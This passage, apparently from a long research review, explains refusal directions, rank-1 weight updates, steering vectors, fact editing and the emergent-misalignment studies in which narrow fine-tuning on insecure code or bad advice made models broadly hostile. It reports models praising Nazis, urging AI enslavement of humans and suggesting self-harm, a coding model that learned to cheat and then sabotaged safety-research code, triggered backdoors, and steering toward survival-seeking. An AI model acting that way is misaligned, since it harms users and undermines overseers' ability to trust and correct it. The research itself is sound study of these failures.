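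The directions did change how the models refused. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made the models stress that they were not human. The one for incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion, and the safety directions made them warn about harm or illegality.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active in all 11 kinds of refusal, while others were active in only one or a few. A direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds also influenced refusal much more broadly than most of the individual directions. The single direction of 2024 therefore seems to combine features shared by all kinds of refusal with features specific to safety refusals. The three models are small by current standards. All had already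 gone through chat training, so the study doesn't show whether the shared features came from pretraining.

### From refusal to character

The refusal direction works for requests about many different topics, so a change along it can affect a model's behavior on far more subjects than those in the training set. A trait axis for malice would also need to work across topics. But refusing is a single kind of response, and a model can refuse for reasons unrelated to morality, such as a missing detail in the question. Adding the direction makes models decline harmless requests too, which doesn't make them more ethical, and refusing less doesn't by itself make a model malicious. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions that it had no reason to refuse.

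Interventions on refusal have some side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the mean-difference direction lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3. When they instead removed a direction optimised to leave harmless answers unchanged, the score fell only to 67.9. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced this loss by 40% on average. Much of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from how researchers calculated the direction.

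Training can also separate compliance from other behaviour. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* studied models that researchers train to comply with all requests so that they can test for dangerous capabilities. This training caused some unwanted changes, but adding questions about the model's character to the training data, or training on synthetic documents, reduced them. How far a change in refusal spreads to the rest of a model's character depends partly on the other training data.

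## Does a low-rank change have to have broad effects?

A low-rank update can change a model's behaviour on every topic or on just one, depending on which inputs trigger it. Inferring a broad change in character from a small, low-rank update therefore requires several further assumptions. Studies before 2025 supported some of these much better than others.

### One output and one trigger

Like the earlier 3 × 3 example, any rank-1 update is a column b times a row aᵀ. For an input x, it adds:

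ΔW·x = b(a·x)

Since a·x is a single number, the update always adds a multiple of the same vector b. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the update and how strongly.

Suppose b points along a trait axis for malice, and three numbers describe each input. The first is present in all text, the second only in medical text and the third only in code. Medical text is then (1, 1, 0), cooking (1, 0, 0) and code (1, 0, 1). The training data consists of bad medical advice, and the model fits it best when the update adds 2b to medical text. Several triggers achieve this:

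| Trigger a | Shift on medical text | Shift on cooking | Shift on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three updates have rank 1 and fit the medical data perfectly. The top one makes the model equally malicious on every topic, while the middle one affects only medicine. These two are also the same size, so you can't tell from an update's size or rank how broad its effects are.

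### What gradient descent finds

Training has to end up with one of these triggers. Suppose it keeps b fixed, starts from a = (0, 0, 0) and minimises half the squared error, (a·x − 2)²/2. Each step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, is then:

a ← a + η(2 − a·x)x

Every step adds a multiple of x to a. The data contains only medical text, so x is always (1, 1, 0), and a can only move in that direction until it reaches (1, 1, 0). The shared feature and the medical feature always appear together, so they get equal weight in a. Cooking and code therefore move half as far as medicine, although the training data includes neither.

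If we add one cooking example that must not shift, the shared feature can no longer contribute, so training ends at (0, 2, 0). Code also stops shifting, even though the data still contains no code, because it was shifting only through the shared feature. This narrow solution has length 2, while the partly broad one has length about 1.41. Without an example that rules it out, gradient descent finds the partly broad solution because it is the shortest one that fits.

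Spillover depends on how similar the topics' inputs to the matrix are. If the shared feature has a strength of 3 instead of 1, medical text is (3, 1, 0), and training on it alone gives (0.6, 0.2, 0). Cooking, now (3, 0, 0), then shifts by 1.8, almost as much as medicine, which shifts by 2.

Real training is more complicated than this example. It changes a and b together in many layers, and in LoRA, b starts at zero while a starts at random values. A shift of 1 may also be too small to change any answer. But the example shows why training on narrow data can produce a broad change even when fitting the data doesn't require one.

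### Editing a single fact

Researchers have built rank-1 updates that are meant to be narrow. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which changes one fact by editing one matrix in one MLP block. They had found that MLP blocks in the middle layers matter most for recalling a fact, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME takes the neuron activations there, k, and finds an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer. It then adds:

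ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ corresponds to b, and C⁻¹k corresponds to a. The matrix C records which activation patterns are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, so multiplying by its inverse makes the trigger rely less on those patterns. If C is computed from the three inputs above and k represents medical text, C⁻¹k is (0, 1, 0). Scaling this to give a shift of 2 produces the narrow trigger (0, 2, 0).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 2,000 false statements in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one when they reworded the prompt, and whether it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model should still have rated physics as the more likely field for other physicists.

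| Method | New answer on reworded prompts | True answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on one fact spread the new answer to almost all similar subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes prevented this, but the model often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded. The rank-1 edit avoided both problems, which shows that a low-rank change can be fairly narrow if its designers deliberately protect everything else.

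That protection is incomplete, because an edit can still affect unrelated answers when the prompt mentions the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They then tested GPT-J by putting the edited statement before each question about a similar subject. This lowered the unedited model's score from 83% to 63%, partly because any preceding sentence can interfere with its answers, but it lowered the ROME-edited model's score from 79% to 33%. A likely reason is that the subject's name triggers the edit regardless of the question, and attention heads can then carry the added vector to later tokens.

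Many narrow edits can also together cause broad damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the score for similar subjects fell steadily as ROME edits accumulated in GPT-J, even while new edits still worked.

A single edit may have broad effects when it concerns morality. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, edited a model's action or moral judgement in one scenario, then tested the model on other scenarios from a benchmark of 1,001. With ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning, one malicious edit lowered moral accuracy across several datasets, and one benevolent edit raised it. This looks like movement along a moral axis, but lower accuracy could also mean that the model had started to repeat the edited verdict, as the edited GPT-2 repeated "Rome".

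### What a broad change requires

The worked example simply assumed that b was a trait axis and that moving along it helped the model fit the data. For real narrow training to change a model's character broadly, five things have to be true:

1. Fine-tuning reuses mechanisms that pretraining built.
2. Some of those mechanisms are trait axes.
3. Moving along a trait axis lowers the loss on the narrow data.
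4. That route is easier to learn than a change specific to the topic.
5. Nothing in the data penalises effects elsewhere.

Before 2025, the evidence was strongest for the reuse of existing mechanisms. It came from the box circuit, the counting models and the surviving toxic neurons, although the safety updates in the artificial language were a partial exception. The evidence for trait axes was substantial but uneven, and there was very little evidence that training would favour them. Whether training penalises side effects depends on the dataset, and fine-tuning GPT-J on single facts had already shown how far a change can spread when it doesn't.

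### Did models have trait axes?

The best evidence came from two 2023 steering studies. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions in which one option showed a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question was whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, and took the difference in activations at the letter. Averaging these differences over the questions gave a steering vector.

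The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, on 50 new questions for each:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
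| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Flattering the user (sycophancy) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Six of the seven vectors could both increase and decrease the behavior they targeted. In the 7-billion-parameter model, most also changed free-text answers, so they represented more than a preference for certain answer letters. Vectors from the pretrained Llama 2 also steered its chat version, especially in layers 10 to 15. The chat model's traits therefore seem to depend partly on directions that pretraining created.

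*Representation Engineering* (2023) found a direction for truthfulness that was consistent across sources of data. Three separate sets of examples, some with as few as ten, each gave a direction that could be used to identify true answers in TruthfulQA. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 chat, using these directions gave the correct answer 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 32% when the models selected answers themselves.

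The same work introduced a fine-tuning method that is low-rank and broad by design. It trains LoRA matrices on ordinary instructions about many subjects so that the model's activations match the original ones plus a multiple of a trait vector. This result shows that a low-rank weight update can reproduce a shift in a trait. But because the trait vector was part of the training target, it doesn't establish whether ordinary narrow training would produce the same shift.

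Later tests weakened the case for clean, general axes. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) applied the multiple-choice method to 40 datasets and two chat models, and measured how much each answer shifted as the steering strength increased. For several datasets, almost half of the answers moved in the wrong direction, and some behaviours hardly responded. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", although these were balanced in the data.

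A behaviour that doesn't respond to steering may have no linear direction, or may be several behaviours that people describe with one word. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports part of this explanation, reporting that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of activations point the same way as the average difference.

On the other hand, Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked well usually kept working when the instructions in the prompt changed, so some traits do have usable directions. But these studies tested each vector on questions about its own trait. They didn't show that writing insecure code and wishing people harm lie along the same axis, which the explanation of emergent misalignment requires.

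### Would training take the trait route?

None of the early studies described so far measured whether moving along a malice axis makes insecure code or bad medical advice easier to predict. The toxicity experiments come closest, but the researchers produced the rejected texts by steering towards toxicity, so moving away from that direction was bound to help.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model on the multiple-choice questions they had used to make the vectors, then asked GPT-4 to rate its free-text answers on a ten-point scale. Training the model to choose answers that showed a wish to survive raised its average rating for that trait from 4.75 to 8.86, so the training had carried over to a new format. Training it to choose sycophantic answers lowered its sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 0, yet adding the sycophancy vector raised the rating to 1.26.

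The model had a direction that made its free-text answers more sycophantic, but fine-tuning didn't move the model along it. The model may have learned something specific to multiple-choice questions instead. This is only one weak counterexample, because the sycophancy ratings were all very low and Panickssery and colleagues didn't tune the training settings. Still, it suggests that training won't necessarily use a trait axis even when the model has one.

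### Fine-tuning as a constant steering vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, July 2025) provides stronger evidence that training can take such a route. The paper studies models that generalise far beyond their fine-tuning data. One had learned to choose the riskier of two options, without labels showing which was riskier, and then described itself as risk-seeking. Others had to work out which city or mathematical function a codename stood for.

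Researchers trained rank-64 LoRA updates to a single MLP block of Google's Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector that each update added at every token. They compared the vectors at 20 tokens from a training example with those at 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities, ignoring sign, were almost always close to 1. The update could have used 64 output directions but mostly used one, even on text unrelated to its training.

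Cosine similarity ignores length, so this result shows that b is constant but not that a·x is. An update that added twice as much to medical text as to cooking text would still get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained fixed vectors to replace the LoRA updates. In the risk task, a single vector added just before the answer worked at least as well as LoRA. In the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the codename, so those results are evidence that a narrow trigger can produce one fixed output, not that the update shifts all text.

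The proposed explanation is that the model already represents the concept, and that circuits for many other tasks use this representation. Training finds the vector for it, and all those tasks change together. The risk results fit this explanation well. For the model trained to choose safe options, the words most similar to the learned vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The function task results fit less well, because repeating the training from different random starts gave fairly dissimilar vectors. Either several vectors have the same effect on later layers, or the explanation is incomplete.

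A constant vector doesn't always change behaviour broadly, either. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Training a constant vector, added whether or not the trigger was present, produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, so that the trigger affects the model's behaviour when it is present.

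Reinforcement learning on maths gives similar results. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights and trained one constant vector for each layer. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% after full fine-tuning and 74% with rank-4 LoRA. Only correct answers in a required format earned a reward, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format. The gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning suggests that some of what training does depends on the input. The vectors act on every kind of text, but Sinii and colleagues tested them only on maths, so their effect on other topics is unknown.

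The clearest example of a low-rank change that stays within its domain involves insecure code. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on either risky financial choices or insecure code, then asked them to describe their own behaviour. After a rank-1 update to one layer, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on insecure code described its code as insecure 85% of the time, compared with 82% after a rank-32 update to every layer.

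They then compared the directions the two kinds of training had produced in the same Qwen model. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and most were close to zero. Vectors from one kind of training produced the other kind of self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. If both datasets had moved the model along one axis for recklessness, the directions should have been much more similar. But the test covered only the models' descriptions of their own habits, so it doesn't rule out a shared axis behind other misbehaviour.

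### When nothing penalises side effects

In the worked example, the model shifted on cooking because no cooking example prevented the shift. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the same pattern in real models. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. For each model, they averaged the change in activations caused by training over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The average change still contained clear signs of the training data. An AI agent that could see these signs identified the general aim of the training in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

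Minder and colleagues studied why the shift occurred in models fine-tuned on documents containing false facts. They removed the shift by resetting that one direction to its value before fine-tuning. All three models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. A constant shift therefore helps a model predict narrow data, where every example shares a subject, but can worsen its predictions on other text, which fine-tuning doesn't measure.

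Adding ordinary web text to the training data supplies the missing penalty, and one web text for every ten training documents was enough to shrink the shift considerably. The shift almost disappeared in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training, which already covers many subjects, left little or no such trace.

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) also found that editing facts by fine-tuning damaged the models' recall of other facts unless unrelated data was included. The models were small and trained entirely on artificial statements. Restricting the rank sometimes made an edit more effective, but the unrelated data was still essential.

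A shift can appear on all text without being a change of character. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the shift in the model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. The vector b in that model clearly carried the subject of its training. Finding out whether b also carried a trait such as malice requires testing the direction itself.

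## Did anyone expect narrow training to change a model broadly?

By 2024, researchers had evidence that training on one task could change how a model responds to every other request. Others had argued that a language model infers what kind of person is writing. In hindsight, these ideas suggest that training on harmful code might make a model harmful in general. Nobody is known to have published that prediction before 2025, and the result surprised most researchers.

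### Training on poems, answering questions about history

Pretrained models often continue a request instead of answering it. For example, a model prompted with "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may add a request for a cake recipe. Developers usually fix this with instruction tuning, fine-tuning on a wide range of requests and answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on a single task would also fix it.

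They fine-tuned all the weights of two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and an early Olmo model, on one dataset at a time. The datasets contained 374 requests for short Python programs, 1,000 maths problems, 571 poems with their titles, 1,000 recipes or 1,000 chess games. For comparison, they instruction-tuned the same models on 1,030 varied examples. Another language model then compared the two versions' answers to general requests, with a correction for length. The table shows how often the narrowly trained model won, where 50% would mean the two were equally good:

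| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every dataset except chess made the models much better at following instructions in general. A model trained only on poems explained in prose how US states got their names. The chess models answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

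The models mostly used the style of their training data only for requests on the same subject. The maths-trained model used the format of its training answers for requests that resembled maths problems. On most other requests, the main sign of its training was that it ended its response with four hash signs and a whole number, as the training answers had. The models had generalised what the examples had in common, which was answering the user.

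Other tests suggest that the pretrained models already had most of what they needed to answer requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to an answer to some other request 80% of the time, slightly more often than after instruction tuning. Training on answers alone, with the requests removed, gave a win rate of 43%. Hewitt and colleagues got 24% without fine-tuning, by using three handwritten rules to adjust the model's word probabilities. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, penalised repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

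The narrowly trained models were still clearly worse than the instruction-tuned ones, and all of them had only 7 billion parameters. Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instructions, although the Olmo developers had not deliberately added any to theirs. For safety, Hewitt and colleagues advised developers who train a model for one task to test it as if they were releasing a general chatbot. They were warning that narrow training could have broad effects, but they gave no reason to expect hostility.

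### Language models as models of authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of the text's likely author, and that these inferences affect what the model writes next. In the essay *Simulators*, published the same year, a writer using the name janus described a pretrained model as a simulator that can produce many different characters without being any of them.

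Both accounts predict that a model will continue a text in keeping with its apparent author. If the text shows someone secretly giving a beginner dangerous code, the model should predict other malicious behavior from that person. But this applies to text in the prompt, and neither account predicted that fine-tuning on one task would change which character the model adopts in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning could instead have taught the model that its usual helpful character writes bad code.

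*Open problems in emergent misalignment* (2025), by members of the team behind the insecure-code study, reports that showing a model examples of insecure code in its prompt did not make it broadly misaligned, though they had not tested this extensively.

Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect* came closer. Nardo argued that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, partly because stories so often pair heroes with villains. A switch to an opposite character fits the 2025 results quite well. However, Nardo was mainly concerned with users who bring out the villain through conversation, and the argument relied on earlier training towards good behaviour. Owain Evans reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that pretrained models without that earlier training also become misaligned, so that training can't be necessary.

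### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley, Evans and their colleagues came to the discovery while studying a different question, whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. They asked a model trained to write insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and it gave itself a low score. The team then decided to check whether the model was right, as Betley explained in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

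Each of the 6,000 training examples pairs a request for code with an answer that contains a security flaw. The requests don't mention security, and the answers contain only code, with no comment or warning. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used an unmodified GPT-4o to score every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The fine-tuned model's answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice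 in response to harmless questions. On another 48 questions, which the researchers had registered in advance, about 6% of its answers were misaligned.

They compared this model with several others:

- A model trained on secure code showed no such misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it.
- Another learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. It gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flaws alone were not enough either.
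- A "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but did not show the same broad misalignment.
- A model trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

Betley and colleagues conclude from the educational version that the assistant's apparent intentions matter more than the code itself. *Nature* published the extended study in 2026, and in the *Peer Review File* a referee suggested the simpler explanation that the educational requests may just provide a strong harmless context that prevents the behaviour from spreading. Both explanations fit this comparison.

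The trigger result is similar to the earlier worked example, where a single cooking example stopped the shift from spreading beyond medicine. The original 6,000 examples included no cases where the model should behave normally.

### Other datasets and models

Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, which produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained another copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences. This copy gave misaligned answers, but mainly when the questions resembled its training data, for example when they began with a list of numbers and asked for a list of words. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o, or from one told to be helpful, showed almost no misalignment.

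Other groups soon found the effect with harmful advice instead of code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, and up to 40% of their answers were misaligned. The effect appeared in chat models with as few as half a billion parameters. With insecure code, however, weaker models usually show much less of it than stronger ones. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time on the selected questions, while GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect. Evans suggests in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026) that a weaker model may not understand why the code is harmful, since that requires noticing the flaw and recognizing that the user doesn't know about it.

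The pretrained model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was harder to test because, after training on insecure code, it answered every question with more code. Betley and colleagues therefore wrote their questions into the code of a small web application for the model to complete. The model often gave misaligned answers, whereas a version trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers, such as a script that made the message "join my cult" pop up, could be either a security flaw or a misaligned answer. Other answers had nothing to do with security, such as telling a bored user to hurt themselves.

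The original setup was artificial, since few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes a more realistic study in which Anthropic researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it for real safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code.

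### How large is the effect?

The fall from 20% on the selected questions to 6% on the registered ones is a good reason for caution. The same *Nature* referee pointed out that, apart from GPT-4o, the models in the submitted study gave misaligned answers to at most about 3% of the registered questions. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* reports that identical training runs with different random seeds give different rates, and that small changes to a question can have a large effect.

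Some attempts to reproduce the result found little. In comments on that post, one person reported that Llama-3.3-70B, trained on the insecure code, gave one strikingly misaligned answer but nothing as bad in 1,000 more tries at the same question. Another found no misalignment in Gemini 1.5 Flash after five answers per question. Someone replied that five may be too few, since Qwen2.5-Coder gives misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, even a set of 40 answers would include no misaligned ones about 13% of the time.

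Critics also question what the standard test counts as misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* gives the example of a model trained on risky financial advice that answers "What is your wish?" with more of the same advice. Like the model that joked about high-growth stocks, it has carried its subject into another conversation, but it hasn't necessarily become hostile to people. If the judge scores such an answer as misaligned, the test overstates the change in character. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* (2026) raises a related concern about automated scoring. Its author checked a small number of answers by hand and concluded that current tests are good for discovering the effect but less suitable for measuring it reproducibly, though the author doesn't take this as a refutation of the effect.

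Betley and colleagues told the referees that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect, because the rate varies with the model and the questions. They had also found differences between the insecure-code and control models on two larger benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Machiavelli (which measures unethical choices in social situations). GPT-4.1 gave far more misaligned answers than GPT-4o on the registered questions too. The comparison with the controls is strong evidence that the effect is real. But the 20% figure comes from one model on eight chosen questions, so it does not show how often such models misbehave in general.

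### The forecast from the wrapper studies

The closest forecast from research on model internals came in 2023, when Jain, Kirk and colleagues warned that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. A chat model that lost its wrapper should become more willing to help with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed this effect in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024), finding that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

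Evans reports that the insecure-code model, by contrast, still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Two other results also count against the loss of a safety wrapper as the main explanation. The educational model was trained on the same code but did not become misaligned, as it should have if training on that code removed a wrapper. And the pretrained Qwen model became misaligned even though it had never been through safety training and so had no safety wrapper.

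The referee made a similar connection to refusal. If a single direction controls refusal across topics, as Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024, a narrow dataset could plausibly switch refusal off everywhere. The referee argued that this made the new result unsurprising and severely limited its novelty. Betley and colleagues replied that losing refusals makes a model easier to misuse, whereas their model behaved badly towards users who had asked for nothing harmful. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that the refusal result is consistent with emergent misalignment, but that it doesn't predict that a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler.

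The referee was partly right, since the discovery of the refusal direction made a broad change of character more plausible. But that discovery didn't indicate that training on insecure code would move a model along a direction for malice.

### Surprise and hindsight

Before releasing their results, the researchers surveyed other researchers who didn't know the results. The participants rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones. When announcing the study, Evans said the participants found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

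This design protects against hindsight bias because respondents didn't know which results were real. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and it measured surprise at particular outcomes, so someone who expected narrow training to have broad effects might still not have expected Hitler to come up.

Evans said in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in mid-2026, that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. Betley and colleagues also write in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted it.

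Many people on Twitter nevertheless said the result was obvious. Mowshowitz thinks most of them were misremembering their earlier beliefs, but some had better grounds. Colin Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, and wrote, "Tbh I did predict it and I'm still surprised." A commentator known as Roon had thought of a chatbot's personality as one of the characters available from pretraining, and so was not surprised that the character changed, but was surprised by how much it changed after training on bad code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said he would not have predicted the result.

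Fraser's prediction was correct but vague, since almost any side effect would have confirmed it. The same is true of the older and more general expectation that AI training will generalise in unwanted ways. To forecast emergent misalignment, someone would have had to predict that the side effects would share a recognisable tendency towards malice, and explain why the educational version of the data wouldn't have the same effect.

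Someone could know much of the explanation and still expect the opposite result. In an online comment, Evans agreed that nothing in the 6,000 examples penalises the model for behaving badly in other conversations. But he said he would still have expected the model to remain helpful and harmless in them, because fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually preserves a model's abilities outside the training data. Nobody could tell which consideration mattered more without running the experiment.

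Soon after the study appeared, a commenter on *Open problems in emergent misalignment* predicted that a low LoRA rank would favour broad misalignment, while a higher rank would make it easier to learn only the narrow habit. He argued that a model already has a detailed understanding of good and bad, so learning to "do bad things" should take a simpler change than learning to write insecure code and behave well otherwise. He hoped to produce broad misalignment at rank 1.

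Later studies produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 update, as Betley and colleagues note in the *Nature* paper. This confirms that a very low-rank change can be enough, but it doesn't show that a higher rank makes the change narrower. The little evidence in the comments doesn't settle that question. The one strikingly misaligned answer from Llama-3.3-70B came from a rank-32 update, while another commenter had tried ranks 2, 4 and 8 on that model and found no misalignment in 100 answers.

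## Did narrow training act through traits the model already represented?

A rank-1 update can make a model broadly misaligned, which shows that the change can be simple but not what its one direction represents. Since 2025, researchers have found directions for malicious and reckless characters that can both produce and suppress misalignment. The best evidence that harmful training depends on directions the model already had comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

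### What would count as proof

Comparing a misaligned model with the original always gives some direction of difference. Steering along it may reproduce the misbehaviour, but the harmful training could have created that direction. A convincing case needs four results:

1. Researchers find the direction in the original model before anyone fine-tunes it on harmful data.
2. Blocking the direction during fine-tuning prevents broad misalignment.
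3. Adding the direction to the original model produces broad misalignment.
4. Matched random directions do neither.

The 2024 refusal experiments also both removed and added a direction, but they removed it from a finished model. Blocking a direction during training better tests what the training relies on. A direction that passes all four tests could still come from either pretraining or the assistant training that follows it, so its origin needs separate evidence.

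### A toxic character in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined what changed inside GPT-4o when it became misaligned. They fine-tuned it on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not.

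To compare the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that researchers also used to break down refusal. It approximates each activation h as a sum of fixed directions d, with most of the strengths a equal to zero:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder had 2.1 million of these directions, or features, and learned them from GPT-4o's activations on some of its pretraining data. The set of features therefore contained nothing learned from the harmful examples. Wang and colleagues narrowed it down in four steps:

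1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and recorded the average strength of each feature.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000.
4. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The most powerful feature ranked tenth. In a public collection of web text, the passages that activated it most were mainly quotes from morally questionable characters. Jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character also activated it strongly. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this feature's activation was enough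 to separate all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the training data, but it also strengthens the character's other traits. That would explain why training moves the model along a trait axis, which studies before 2025 had left open. Steering supports the claim about loss only indirectly, because it shows how a feature changes a model's answers, not how much the feature helps the model fit the training data.

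Reinforcement learning provides further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so it is unlikely to have taught the model a malicious character from scratch. A version without safety training sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy persona". After supervised training on bad advice, versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training.

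However, the results point to several features rather than a single one for malice. Several of the ten features respond to sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas a satire feature did cause errors. Different datasets strengthened different mixtures of features, and steering with a single feature never exactly reproduced a fine-tuned model's misbehavior.

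Wang and colleagues identified the features only after the models were misaligned, by studying those models. They also steered the models after training, so they did not test whether the training depended on these features.

### Quick re-alignment

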